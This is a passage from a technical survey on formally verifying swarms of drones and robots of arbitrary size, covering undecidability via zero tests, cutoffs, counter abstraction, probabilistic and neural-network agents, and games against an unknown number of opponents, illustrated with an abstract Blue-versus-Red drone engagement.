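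If r + 1 Red drones can reach the site in a fight with n Blue drones, they can also reach it when Blue has n + 100, because the model includes a run in which the extra 100 do nothing. Restricting the proof to fights in which Red's m drones don't outnumber Blue's n therefore makes no difference. For identical drones that meet in pairs, the tolerance r makes no difference either. If one Red drone can get through in some fight, a larger fight can contain r + 1 copies of it side by side, letting r + 1 Red drones through. So unless Blue's program keeps every Red drone out at every size, it can't guarantee any fixed limit on how many get through.

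A defense that relies on having enough drones needs a different kind of rule, for example that a Red drone can cross a sector only if no Blue drone there is free to stop it. This rule depends on something being absent, as do the rule that a drone may enter only an empty grid cell and a line in Blue's program such as "if no hostile is left in this sector, return to patrol". In the Petri net, each is a zero test, a move that is possible only when some counter is zero.

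Außerlechner and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Guarded Protocols*, distinguish two kinds of guard, or condition that must hold before a unit can move. A disjunctive guard requires at least one other unit to be in a suitable state, so adding units can only help satisfy it. A conjunctive guard requires all other units to be in suitable states, so a single unit in the wrong state blocks the move. An absence test is a conjunctive guard. Emerson and Kahlon (2003), in *Model Checking Guarded Protocols*, determined which combinations of these guards with pairwise meetings and broadcasts remain decidable.

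### Simulating a computer with absence tests

If Blue's program can test two sectors separately for absence, safety for all force sizes becomes undecidable. The proof adapts a standard argument about two-counter machines. Such a machine has a finite list of instructions and two counters that start at zero. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter and goes to another instruction. The other kind subtracts 1 from a counter and goes to one instruction if the counter is positive, or just goes to a different instruction if it is zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one halts.

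For any such machine, one can write templates for an engagement that imitates it:

1. The number of Red drones in sector A is the value of the first counter, and the number in sector B is the value of the second. All other Red drones wait in reserve.
2. One Blue command drone keeps the current instruction in its local state.
3. To add 1 to the first counter, the command drone meets a Red drone from the reserve, which moves to sector A.
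4. To subtract 1, it meets a Red drone in sector A, which goes back to the reserve. This can't happen if the sector is empty.
5. If no hostile is left in sector A, the command drone takes the branch for zero. It handles sector B in the same way.
6. On reaching the halt instruction, the command drone enters the bad state.

The reserve limits how high the counters can go. If it is empty when the machine has to add 1, the run gets stuck without reaching the bad state. A machine that halts does so after finitely many steps, so the sum of its counters never exceeds some number K, and a fight with m = K Red drones reaches the bad state. If the machine never halts, no fight reaches the bad state, however large m is. An algorithm that decides whether Blue's program is safe for all n and m would therefore also decide whether the machine halts, which is impossible.

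Red's behavior is unusually restricted in this construction, because its drones change sectors only when they meet the command drone. If they could move on their own, they would make the count wrong. But Blue drones can be the counters instead, if the program can test that no companion is left in a sector. Red then doesn't need to do anything, and the difficulty comes entirely from Blue's program.

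The construction also assumes a single command drone. If all Blue drones run the same program, several might take command. They can avoid this if a drone can check that the post is vacant and occupy it in one indivisible step. If these are separate steps, two drones can both find the post vacant and both take it. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) addresses the same problem for identical processes that share counters and can test them for zero. Roupin makes all the participating processes carry out every instruction together. With p participants, a counter that should hold v holds p × v, which is zero exactly when v is, so the simulation stays correct. His theorem confirms that zero tests on several counters make the question undecidable for identical processes too.

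A single absence test isn't enough for this proof. *Model Checking Vector Addition Systems with one zero-test* (2012) cites Reinhardt's proof that reachability remains decidable with a zero test on one counter, and also with hierarchical tests. With hierarchical tests, Blue's program could check whether sector A is clear and whether A and B are both clear, but never whether B alone is clear. *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests* (Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota, 2025) shows that deciding reachability with such nested tests takes at most Ackermannian time. This is the same kind of growth as for broadcast, but the bound becomes primitive recursive if the number of counters is fixed.

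Testing for absence also does less harm to decidability in the property being verified than in the drones' program. Whether a run can end with no Blue drone left in the field depends on exact counts, but it is decidable as long as no drone acts on a zero test during the run. According to Roupin, deciding whether a VASS can reach an exact configuration is Ackermann-complete, while deciding whether it can reach a control state is EXPSPACE-complete.

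The problem becomes decidable again if Blue's sensors can miss any hostile at any time. A worst-case model must then let a drone conclude that a sector is clear even when it isn't, so the zero test becomes an ordinary choice and the system is a plain Petri net again. A designer with good sensors can use the same model. A proof of safety still holds, because the model's runs include all the real ones, but the model may raise false alarms based on mistakes that the real sensors would never make.

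### A fixed number of robots on a growing ring

Robots' positions can make verification undecidable even if the number of robots never changes. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that move between the nodes of a ring of any size. The robots have no memory of past actions, no radio and no shared sense of direction. Each one repeatedly looks at where all the others are, computes a move and makes it. A typical safety property is that no two robots ever occupy the same node.

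If the robots act asynchronously, safety is undecidable. Sangnier and colleagues simulate a two-counter machine with 42 robots, a number they didn't try to minimize. Distances between certain robots encode the counters, so the size of the ring limits the counters just as the reserve of Red drones did. Two other robots stand on either side of a free node. When the simulation starts, one of them decides to move to that node but delays. The other moves there only if the simulated machine halts. The first robot then completes its move, based on an outdated observation, and the two collide.

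Safety becomes decidable, and is in NP, if all robots look and move together in each step, or if any subset of them may do so (the semi-synchronous mode). This is partly because the paper's definition of safety allows the robots to start from any arrangement that isn't already bad. The arrangement just before the first bad one in a run is therefore a permitted start, so checking single steps is enough. This argument doesn't work for asynchronous robots, because they all start ready to look, whereas robots in the middle of a run may be acting on old observations. It also wouldn't work for a Blue force that has to be safe only from one chosen formation.

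If an algorithm calls for at most one robot to move in any arrangement, the synchronous and asynchronous modes lead to the same arrangements, and safety is decidable in every mode. A program can also check whether an algorithm has this property. Verifying that the robots reach a goal is harder than verifying safety, and is undecidable in every mode.

Drones in a fight are closer to the asynchronous case, since each acts on sensor or radio data from a moment ago. A shared clock with fixed rounds would make the proofs easier, but only if Red couldn't disturb it.

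### Shared stocks and unique names

Work from 2026 locates the boundary between decidable and undecidable questions more exactly for two features of real swarms. One is a shared stock, such as spare batteries at a base, which drones add to and take from. Roupin's model represents stocks as counters that all start at zero. If the program never tests whether a stock is empty, deciding whether any process can reach a bad state takes polynomial time. If one process can increase a stock, more processes can follow the same path and make it as large as necessary. Without tests for zero, deciding whether all the processes can end in a chosen state together, such as every drone being home, also takes polynomial time. With a single counter, both questions can be decided in polynomial time even if the program tests for zero.

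The problem's complexity depends on the counters' starting values. If a counter starts at 1, like a base with one free landing pad, the first drone to use it becomes different from all the others. This recreates the single special unit, and with it the higher complexity of an ordinary VASS. In Roupin's undecidability proof, the number of counters tested for zero grows with the length of the program, so it remains open whether some fixed number would already make the problem undecidable.

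The other feature is names, such as serial numbers. A finite-state template can't store names from an unlimited range. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that can. Each unit has local registers, and all units can read and write a few shared ones. Units can copy values, compare them for equality and generate them. If a generated value may coincide with an earlier one, deciding whether any unit can reach a bad state, with no limit on the number of units, is PSPACE-complete. If every generated value must be new, the problem is undecidable, even with only two shared registers and two local ones.

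In the proof, units use new values as identities to elect a leader, and the rest form a chain that stores a queue of messages in order, much as Esparza's row of units stores a tape. The problem becomes decidable again if each unit has only one local register or the whole system has only one shared register. With one local register, however, no primitive recursive function bounds the time needed to decide it.

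Blue's designers can give every drone a unique serial number and still use the decidable version by verifying a model in which drones may share numbers. Every run with unique numbers is also a run of that model, so if no run of the model is bad, the real program is safe for swarms of any size. This check can again raise a false alarm, in this case about a bad run in which two drones share a number.

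## Verifying one swarm of every size: cutoffs and abstraction

An engineer can sometimes prove a property for every swarm size by checking only small swarms. A cutoff is a number c such that checking systems of up to c agents settles whether the property holds for all larger ones. Once someone has found a cutoff, a finite number of ordinary model-checking runs covers every swarm size.

### Checking j drones instead of n

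In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio prove that a property mentioning j agents at a time holds for every swarm of j or more agents if and only if it holds for a swarm of exactly j, which is the smallest cutoff possible. "No drone leaves its area" mentions one drone at a time, so it is enough to check a single drone. "No two drones are ever in the same cell" mentions two, so it is enough to check a swarm of two.

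The theorem has strict conditions:

1. All agents are copies of one template with finitely many local states, and they all start in the same one.
2. At each step, either one agent acts alone or all agents take the same action together.
3. An agent's next local state depends only on its current one and on its own action.
4. Any agent that isn't taking part in a step stays as it is.
5. The property makes a demand on every run and doesn't mention "the next step".

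The proof turns runs of one swarm into runs of the other. Deleting all but j drones from a run of n drones leaves a legal run, because none of the remaining moves depended on a deleted drone. In the other direction, the proof starts with a run of j drones and adds n − j drones that copy drone 1. When drone 1 acts alone, the copies make the same move one after another. When all drones act together, the copies can join in because they are in the same local state as drone 1. The copying adds steps to the run, so the property can't refer to the next step. If such references were allowed, properties could be used to count the drones, and the problem would become undecidable.

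Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested the theorem on robots that each move along their own track with a position sensor that may be off by one. The property was that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. The property mentions two robots, so their tool checked a swarm of two. That model had 201 states, and checking it took less than 0.1 seconds. They also checked larger swarms without the theorem. Thirty robots gave about 10^27 states and took 18 seconds, 60 gave about 10^57 and took 868 seconds, and the run for 90 did not finish within an hour.

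Part of the running example meets these conditions. Blue's template can model Red's actions by allowing a drone to be lured or shot down at any moment. Checking one drone then proves property 1, that no Blue drone leaves its area, for all n and m. This works only if what Red can do to a drone doesn't depend on the other Blue drones. It doesn't work for property 3, which limits how many Red drones reach the site, because each attacker that one Blue drone stops changes what the others face.

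Outside these conditions, a cutoff may not exist. For example, if Blue drones pair off and keep their partners, every drone can end up with a partner only when n is even, so the result for any one size doesn't hold for all larger sizes. A cutoff can also exist but be too large to check, as with the Petri nets described earlier that count to 2^(2^n).

### From individual drones to occupied states

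Another approach is to build one small model that stands for swarms of every size. An abstraction leaves out details of the global state, and the choice of details determines which properties the small model can still prove. Two abstractions matter here. Counter abstraction is the name for the counting used in the previous sections, which forgets which drone is in which local state. Zero-one abstraction records only which local states are occupied and forgets how many drones are in them. (Papers on swarms often call both of them counter abstraction.)

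Take six Blue drones, of which drone 3 sights a hostile, opens fire and is shot down:

| Event | Counts: patrol, pursue, engage, return, destroyed | Occupied local states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | patrol |
| Drone 3 sights a hostile | 5, 1, 0, 0, 0 | patrol, pursue |
| Drone 3 opens fire | 5, 0, 1, 0, 0 | patrol, engage |
| Red shoots drone 3 down | 5, 0, 0, 0, 1 | patrol, destroyed |

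The counts still depend on the size of the swarm, because a swarm of seven starts with 7, 0, 0, 0, 0. The sets in the last column don't depend on size, since a swarm of six and a swarm of 6,000 both start with only "patrol" occupied. Five local states allow only 31 nonempty sets.

The drawback is that some moves now have two possible outcomes. When a pursuing drone opens fire, "pursue" becomes empty if that drone was the only pursuer, but stays occupied if others are still pursuing. The set does not record which is the case, so the abstract model has to allow both.

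Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, turn this idea into a complete model. For a property that mentions j drones, the construction goes as follows:

1. Keep j drones as individuals, since the property is about them.
2. Replace all the others with the set of local states they occupy, which at the start is just "patrol".
3. For every move that a drone in an occupied state could make, add a growing version, in which other drones stay behind in the old state, and a shrinking version, in which the last drone leaves it.
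4. When all drones act together, move every state in the set at once. Allow this only if every occupied state permits the action.

For property 1, Blue needs a sixth local state, "outside". One Blue drone has 6 possible states, the rest of Blue has 63 possible sets, and Red has 31. The abstract model therefore has at most 6 × 63 × 31 = 11,718 states, plus whatever the surroundings require, and this number is the same for all n and m.

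Esparza's short algorithm, described in the previous section, uses only the growing version of each move. This is enough when an occupied state can never prevent an action. The shrinking version matters for joint actions, such as all drones flying home together, which is possible only once the last drone has left "engage".

Zero-one abstraction removes the dependence on n and m but not on the number of local states. On the grid of 100 cells, each drone has 500 local states, so there are about 3 × 10^150 possible sets of local states for each force and about 10^301 combinations for both. Tracking every drone individually in a 50-against-50 fight gives fewer global states, about 10^270. An engineer who knows that no force will exceed 50 drones may therefore gain nothing from the abstraction on a detailed map. Symbolic methods can help with both models, but a proof for every size works best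 when the drones' programs are very simple.

### What a proof on the abstract model covers

One model simulates another if it can match every run of the other, step by step, with the individually tracked drones in the same local states. The abstract model simulates every real swarm of more than j drones. It matches a real run by taking the shrinking version of a move when the drone that moved was alone in its local state, and the growing version otherwise.

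A universal property is one that every run must satisfy. If an engineer proves it for the abstract model, it holds for every swarm of more than j drones, because any violating run in such a swarm would have a matching violation in the abstract model. Swarms of exactly j drones need a separate check. The number j + 1 is an emergence threshold, meaning that the property holds at that size and every larger one. An existential property requires only that some run of a certain kind exist. Finding such a run in the abstract model proves the property for a real swarm only if the real swarm can match that run.

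This makes the method sound, so every property it proves is true. It isn't always complete, so it may fail to prove some true properties in its class. Suppose each drone leaves patrol once and never goes back. With any finite number of drones, patrol is empty after enough departures. But the abstract model includes an endless run that always uses the growing version, in which drones keep leaving and patrol never empties. Only a swarm with infinitely many drones could do this. The model checker would report this run as a counterexample, and the engineer couldn't tell from the report whether a real swarm had the fault.

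A time limit removes these false alarms in some models. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell prove that, for the agents they study, a large enough real swarm can match the abstract model for any given number of steps b. Only finitely many moves fit into b steps, so a large enough swarm has the drones to keep every required state occupied. Within b steps, a violation therefore occurs in the abstract model exactly when it occurs in some real swarm.

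### Two algorithms for keeping robots together

The alpha algorithm is a simple program for keeping a swarm together by short-range radio. A robot counts as connected if it has enough neighbors within range. If it loses its connection while moving forward, it turns around. When it reconnects, it turns 90 degrees left or right at random and continues. Kouvaros and Lomuscio modeled the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap around, with a radio range of one cell and all robots starting in the same cell. They asked whether every robot knows that it will be connected infinitely often.

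The property failed on the abstract model with one tracked robot. This could have been a false alarm, so the tool looked for a cutoff. It compared real swarms of increasing size with abstract models that track one robot fewer, until a real swarm could match the abstract one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that this search may never end, because a cutoff doesn't always exist. An extra robot can block a joint action by being in a state that doesn't permit it, so the comparison requires that any extra robot can always catch up with one of the others and join in.

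In this case, the search took about nine minutes and found a cutoff of 3. The model of three robots had 177,243 states, and checking it took 15 seconds. The property failed there, so it fails for every swarm of three or more robots. In the run that violates it, two robots set off east and the third sets off west. The third then turns around and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. Without the cutoff, checking larger swarms quickly became impractical. Five robots took 197 seconds, and the check for seven timed out.

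The result covers any number of robots but only one small arena. It also depends on letting robots share a cell, so that one can still end up alone however many there are. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their method can't handle collision avoidance, because it assumes a finite environment. Drones in a real swarm would have to avoid each other.

In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for emergence thresholds directly. Their procedure always finishes and gives a number t such that the property either holds for all swarms of t or more robots or fails for all of them. Checking one swarm of size t then shows which. To find t, the procedure follows the abstract model's runs as branches of a tree. It stops a branch when a cycle has repeated a number of times that depends on how deeply the property nests phrases such as "eventually" and "always". It then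 adds up how many robots each branch needs for all its moves and takes the largest total. The resulting t may not be the smallest threshold.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the beta algorithm, in which a robot also considers whether its neighbors can still detect a robot that it has lost. For a 5 × 5 arena, they calculated a threshold of 16. The property was that every robot knows the swarm will eventually form one connected cluster and stay that way. They conclude that it fails for all swarms of 16 or more, but they had not built a tool, and they say only that a model checker "would return false". Even a threshold of 16 can be too large to use, because 16 robots can occupy 25 cells in 25^16 ways, or about 2 × 10^22, and the alpha run on a grid of the same size had already timed out at seven robots.

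### Robots that act by chance

The models so far have no probabilities. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, add them to the robots' behavior while still assuming the worst case for everything else. A scheduler chooses which robot acts next and which available action it takes, and chance determines the outcome. Verification checks whether the probability of some event stays below a limit whatever the scheduler does. This would suit a fight in which Blue's missiles have a known hit rate and Red chooses its moves freely.

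The general problem is undecidable, even without probabilities, so the procedure is only partial. If the limit holds on the abstract model, it holds for every swarm with more robots than the property mentions, and the tool then checks the one remaining size. If the limit fails on the abstract model, the procedure gives no answer.

Lomuscio and Pirovano tested the tool on foraging. A robot in the nest starts searching with probability 0.5 and finds food with probability 0.3 at each step of its search. It then fetches the food, or goes home if it has searched for too long. The tool proved that, for any number of robots, the probability of bringing home two units of food within 6 steps is at most 0.5. Of the six limits they tried, the lowest it could prove were 0.75 for 8 steps, 0.9 for 10, 0.95 for 12 and 0.99 for 14. Robots in this model act one at a time, so a step is one action by one robot.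 If every robot acted in each step, adding robots would raise the probability much faster.

With a maximum search time of 3 and food up to 3 steps away, the abstract model had 277,593 states and almost 9 million transitions. It took 48 seconds to build, and checking a property on it took about 50 milliseconds. The largest model completed had 604,125 states and took 140 seconds to build. Each construction was stopped after 150 seconds, and at a search time of 5, the model with food up to 3 steps away already exceeded that limit. The growth in size and build time came from making a single robot's program slightly more detailed and did not depend on the number of robots.

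*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, a longer paper by Lomuscio and Pirovano, extends the method to several agent templates with any number of agents each. In one example, some robots on a track have a sensor that may be off by up to two units. When the sensor indicates that a robot has reached the target, the robot halts and broadcasts a stop signal to robots without sensors. The probability that a robot without a sensor stops outside the target increases with the number of robots that have one, because a single early signal is enough. For unlimited numbers, the abstract model gives a probability of 1. The largest model with a fixed number of robots had seven robots and 15.7 million states, and took about 16 minutes to build and check.

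The same thing happens to property 3. If each Red drone independently has a 1% chance of getting past Blue, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% for 100 drones and over 99% for 500. If the property allows r drones through, the probability still approaches 1, but at larger m. No upper bound below 1 then holds for every m, so a useful bound has to be given for a specific size of Red's force.

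Large numbers can also make a swarm more predictable. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, considers swarms in which all agents act at every step and choose their actions at random. In a big enough swarm, at least one agent almost certainly takes each possible action, so in the abstract model, every possible action occurs. For properties with a time limit, this gives a procedure that always determines whether an emergence threshold exists and, if so, computes one.

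The threshold comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is about how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. Suppose an agent can follow 1,000 equally likely courses within the time limit. The swarm then needs about 11,500 agents for a 99% chance that each course has at least one agent following it. The method doesn't look for the smallest threshold, so a smaller swarm may be large enough. The calculation assumes that agents choose independently and at random, so it doesn't apply to Red drones whose commander selects one course for all of them.

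### Agents with neural networks

Many drones will use neural networks to interpret sensor data, and a network's behavior is much harder to write down as a short list of rules. In a 2024 paper, Kouvaros and colleagues model swarms of unspecified size in which each agent has a neural network for perception and ordinary program rules that determine which actions are available. All agents act at once in every round. An agent's next state depends on its own state and action, the environment's action and the set of actions performed anywhere in the swarm. For instance, it can depend on whether any agent guarded, but not on which agents did or how many.

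Kouvaros and colleagues use a guarding game as their example. Every agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points when it guards and gains 1 when it rests while another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3 points. An agent dies when it has no points left. They trained the network by reinforcement learning in games with four agents. It has a single input, the agent's health, and two hidden layers of four neurons each. Its output determines whether the agent volunteers to guard. A volunteer may still rest, so the program leaves some choices open.

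The first property was existential: for any two agents, some course of events leaves both alive after k steps. It holds for two agents when k = 2. For k = 3, 4 and 5, it fails with two agents and holds with three or more, so the emergence threshold is 3. Two agents aren't enough because each has to guard once in the first two steps, which leaves both with 2 points, and whoever guards in the third step dies. Three agents can take turns guarding and recover in between. The check of three agents over five steps took 133 seconds. Runs with six agents, which the proof didn't need, timed out after an hour when k was 4 or more.

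The second property was universal: in every course of events, m given agents are alive after k steps. Kouvaros and colleagues checked it on the abstract model, with these times:

| Tracked agents | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 s | 3.60 s | over 1 hour | 16.90 s | 20.59 s | over 1 hour |
| 3 | 1.75 s | 16.03 s | over 1 hour | 42.74 s | 2,196.70 s | over 1 hour |

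The property is false from the first step on. Nothing forces a volunteer to guard, so all agents may rest, lose their 3 points and die. The longest completed run took 37 minutes to find a failure that the tool finds within two seconds when k = 1. Checking three steps also took longer than checking four or five. The tool translates each question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and the size of such a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve.

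The networks are tiny, and the game has no map and no opponent. The experiment shows that a tool can in principle verify swarms of any size whose agents perceive through neural networks, but only for a few steps, far fewer than the 100 needed to check the recall order's deadline.

The paper also shows that extra agents can copy an existing agent without changing the set of actions. Adding agents therefore never rules out behavior, as in the decidable models of the previous section, so a larger Blue force can't guarantee anything that a smaller one doesn't. The threshold of 3 was possible only because the first property concerns whether survival is possible.

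### Adding a second force

With the multi-template method of Lomuscio and Pirovano, Red can have its own template in the abstract model. The global state consists of the individually tracked drones, the set of local states that other Blue drones occupy, the corresponding set for Red, and the state of the environment. A result for this model covers all pairs of sizes in which each force has more drones than the property mentions. Fights in which one force has exactly that number need separate checks.

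In this framework, an agent acts alone, together with the environment, or together with every other agent, so Blue and Red drones can't act on each other directly. A shot therefore takes two steps. A Blue drone fires, and the environment records a shot in sector A. Then some Red drone in sector A takes the hit, and the environment clears the record. The environment has finitely many states, so it can track only a limited number of shots in flight.

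Property 1 can still be verified this way. The environment records that a decoy is crossing the boundary, and the checker looks for a run in which the tracked Blue drone follows it out. The rule that makes pursuers turn back at the boundary excludes such a run for all n and m, as it did in the previous section.

Whether property 2 still holds depends on how the recall order is sent. A broadcast that reaches every Blue drone is a joint action, which moves the whole set from "not informed" to "informed" in one step, so the proof works for any n. In this framework, Red drones must also take part in a joint action. The modeler can let them do so without changing state, or give them a jamming state in which a single drone can block the broadcast. With that state, the proof fails unless the adversary model limits how long jamming can last.

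If drones pass the order on one at a time, the growing version of each move lets uninformed drones remain forever, so the checker reports a false alarm even though the order would eventually reach everyone. Adding a fixed deadline doesn't help, because the property is then false for large swarms. For example, an order that reaches one new drone each second can't reach 100 drones in ten seconds.

Property 3 can be written for a fixed number r in two ways. The environment can count arrivals up to r + 1, as the nest in the foraging model counts units of food. This works if drones arrive one at a time, but in the 2024 model the environment reacts only to the set of actions, so two drones that arrive in the same round would count as one. Alternatively, the checker can track r + 1 Red drones individually and verify that they are never all at the site at the same time. With five local states per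 drone, tracking 11 drones for r = 10 multiplies the number of abstract states by 5^11, or about 49 million.

Neither version makes the property easier to prove. As in the previous section, if one Red drone can reach the site, others can repeat its moves, so the abstract model allows either no breach or any number of breaches. Finding that any number of breaches is possible is often correct for a claim about every m, but it may be a false alarm for a claim about forces of similar size.

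The abstraction cannot express force ratios, including conditions such as m ≤ n. Suppose each Blue interceptor can stop exactly one Red attacker, and compare 100 interceptors against one attacker with one interceptor against 100 attackers. In both fights, the occupied Blue state is "engage", the occupied Red state is "inbound", and the actions that occur are "intercept" and "advance". Because the abstract states are identical, any rule based on them must give both fights the same result. If the modeler assumes that interceptors stop every attacker, the model is unsound because it implies that one Blue drone can hold off 100 Red ones. If the modeler assumes that some attackers may get through, the model is sound but permits a breach even when Blue outnumbers Red a hundred to one.

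The 2024 model has the same limit even without an abstraction. Its agents can't react to how many others took an action, which is why the zero-one abstraction gives exact answers for it. The model therefore can't represent an agent program that assigns one interceptor to each attacker.

Finer counts raise the limit but do not remove it. A model could record exact numbers from 0 to 10 and group everything above as "more than 10". Its comparisons of the forces would be correct as long as no local state held more than 10 drones, but 20 against 1,000 would be recorded the same way as 1,000 against 20. With five local states, each force would have up to 12^5 = 248,832 combinations of counts, and the two together about 6 × 10^10. Keeping exact counts for all sizes leads back to the Petri nets of the previous section, where a rule that compares two unlimited numbers can act as a test for zero and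 make the problem undecidable.

Other methods for swarms of unspecified size do deal with proportions. Kouvaros and colleagues cite 2018 work on calculating fault-tolerance ratios, which concern the share of faulty agents that a swarm can tolerate. A fight is harder in at least one respect, because Red can choose where to concentrate its drones. Even if Blue has more drones overall, Red may outnumber it in the one sector that matters, so a proof based on ratios would need a separate count for each sector.

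## Games against an unknown number of opponents

In the previous two sections, Blue's program was fixed and only Red had choices left. Suppose instead that Blue's designers have not yet written the program and want to know whether some Blue strategy works against every Red strategy and every Red size. This is a game, and some games of this kind are undecidable. The designers can still write a program by hand and check it with the methods already described.

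The question of whether Blue can win against any number m of Red drones has two versions. In the weaker version, Blue needs a winning strategy for each m and may use a different one each time. In the stronger version, a single strategy has to work for every m, because Blue doesn't know how many Red drones are coming. Suppose Blue has only two options. It can spread its drones out in a screen, which holds the site against one or two Red drones but no more, or mass them for an ambush, which stops three or more but lets one or two slip past. Blue then has a winning strategy for each m, but no single strategy that wins for every m.

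### One player against k opponents

In *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games*, Bertrand and colleagues study the stronger version. A player called Eve tries to reach a target vertex in a finite graph against k opponents, who may collude. The number k is fixed, but Eve doesn't know it. At each vertex, all players choose actions at the same time, and the combination determines the next vertex. Since the opponents can act as one, we need only record, for each edge and each of Eve's actions, the values of k for which the opponents can bring about that move. If they can bring about several moves, they choose which one occurs.

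In the running example, Eve is Blue's commander and the opponents are Red's drones. Her target is the end of the engagement with the site intact, so the vertices have to include a clock. Give her a scout that reports "few" if Red has one or two drones and "many" if it has three or more. To solve the game, an algorithm adds to each vertex the set of values of k that are still possible. The result is an ordinary two-player game called the knowledge game:

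| Vertex | Values of k still possible | Blue's move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, … | send the scout | "few" or "many" |
| Report "few" | 1, 2 | screen | site holds |
| Report "many" | 3, 4, 5, … | ambush | site holds |

Blue wins without knowing k at the start. But suppose a large Red force can hide some of its drones, so that the scout may report "few" for any k. After that report, Blue can't rule out any value of k, and the screen fails for k = 3 while the ambush fails for k = 1. Blue now has no winning strategy, although it would win for each k if it knew k at the start.

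In the knowledge game, Eve's adversary may make any move consistent with at least one remaining value of k, and he doesn't have to choose k in advance. Eve wins the original game exactly when she wins this one.

### Why uncertainty about k is expensive

If Eve knew k, this would be a reachability game on the original graph, which is solvable in polynomial time. Not knowing k makes the problem PSPACE-complete. If the conditions on the edges divide the possible values of k into b blocks, there can be up to 2^b knowledge sets, and the knowledge game needs a copy of the graph for each.

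Polynomial memory is still enough, because Eve's knowledge set can only shrink. Each condition can shrink it at most once, since after that every remaining value satisfies the condition. In one play, Eve therefore learns something at most as many times as there are different conditions. Between those moments, her knowledge is constant and the game is an ordinary one on the original graph. An algorithm can solve these games one at a time, following one branch of possible discoveries to its end before going back to try another. It needs to store only the current branch, although there may be exponentially many branches.

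The problem is also PSPACE-hard. The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, which are logical formulas in which "for all" and "there is" can alternate. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The proof translates each formula into a graph on which Eve wins if and only if the formula is true.

### What the solvers can handle

If Eve can win from a vertex with a given knowledge set, she can also win there with any smaller set, because a smaller set means she knows more. For each vertex, an algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest winning sets. These sets form an antichain, meaning that none contains another. After the unreliable report "few", the antichain consists of {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, …}. Blue's designers could read this as an intelligence requirement to find out whether Red has more than two drones before Blue chooses a plan.

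The antichain algorithms work backward from the target. They add a vertex with a knowledge set if Eve has an action there after which every possible next vertex, with her updated knowledge, is already winning. One version first lists all knowledge sets that could matter, and the other builds them as needed. Bertrand and colleagues compared both with the older branch-by-branch search. Their graphs had up to 126 vertices and hundreds of edges, with 2,048 to 32,768 possible knowledge sets per vertex. They solved knowledge games with thousands of vertices within their limit of five minutes. These are the times for two families of test games, whose graphs grow in proportion to a size parameter:

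| Test game | Size parameter | All sets listed first | Sets built as needed | Branch-by-branch search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve loses | 10 | 3.8 s | 0.07 s | 109 s |
| Eve loses | 12 | 82 s | 0.96 s | over 5 min |
| Eve loses | 15 | over 5 min | 67 s | over 5 min |
| Eve wins | 10 | 3.6 s | 0.07 s | under 1 ms |
| Eve wins | 15 | over 5 min | 66 s | under 1 ms |

The older search is very fast when it finds a winning strategy early. At size 10, it examined 31 small games in the family that Eve wins and 19,728,201 in the one that she loses. It also covers only one starting vertex, while the antichain algorithms find every position from which Eve can win. On random formulas with seven variables, the older search always ran out of time. Building sets as needed was about a thousand times faster there than listing them first, but its time in the table still roughly quadruples with each step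 in size. At that rate, size 20 would take about 19 hours.

For a swarm, 126 vertices is very few, because five identical Blue drones with five local states each, and no positions, already have 126 possible counts of drones in each state. Red can have any number of drones only because the model gives them no local states. Also, k never falls, so if Blue shoots Red drones down, the vertices have to record the losses, and finitely many vertices can record only a limited number. The method therefore suits a small Blue unit with few options better than a fight between two large forces.

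### A coalition that doesn't know its own size

Blue may also be unsure how many agents it has, for instance after losses that nobody saw. Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar (2020) study a coalition in this position. Its potential members are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has a strategy prepared in advance. The environment secretly picks k, and only agents 1 to k take part. They all see which vertices the game visits, but they can't send messages. The coalition has to keep the game within safe vertices for every k.

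Agents can learn something about how many of them there are by choosing different actions. In one example, agent 2 plays b on the first move and every other agent plays a. If agent 1 is alone, nobody plays b, and the game moves to a vertex reached only in that case. If there are two or more agents, exactly one plays b and the game takes another route. Later, a lone agent must play b to stay safe, while the agents in a larger group must all play a. Agents that remember the route know which action to play. Bertrand and colleagues show that no strategy based only on the current vertex can win this game.

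Deciding whether a coalition has a winning strategy is PSPACE-hard, and an algorithm can do it in exponential space. The paper leaves the exact complexity open. The algorithm unfolds the graph into a tree and ends a branch when it reaches an unsafe vertex or one that has already occurred on that branch. It can stop at a repeated vertex because the coalition only needs to stay safe, so it can repeat what it did there before. The tree can still be exponentially large.

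A winning strategy may also need exponential memory. In the paper's example, the route through the graph shows which primes on a list divide the number of agents. With 20 primes, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible routes to remember.

In the undecidable team games described earlier, each teammate could see things the others couldn't. Here all the agents see the same sequence of vertices, so they can base their choices on a shared history. Blue drones spread around a site would all need the same information about the fight to meet this assumption. The model represents Red only through the environment's choices and has no separate parameter for Red's size.

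### One order for every drone

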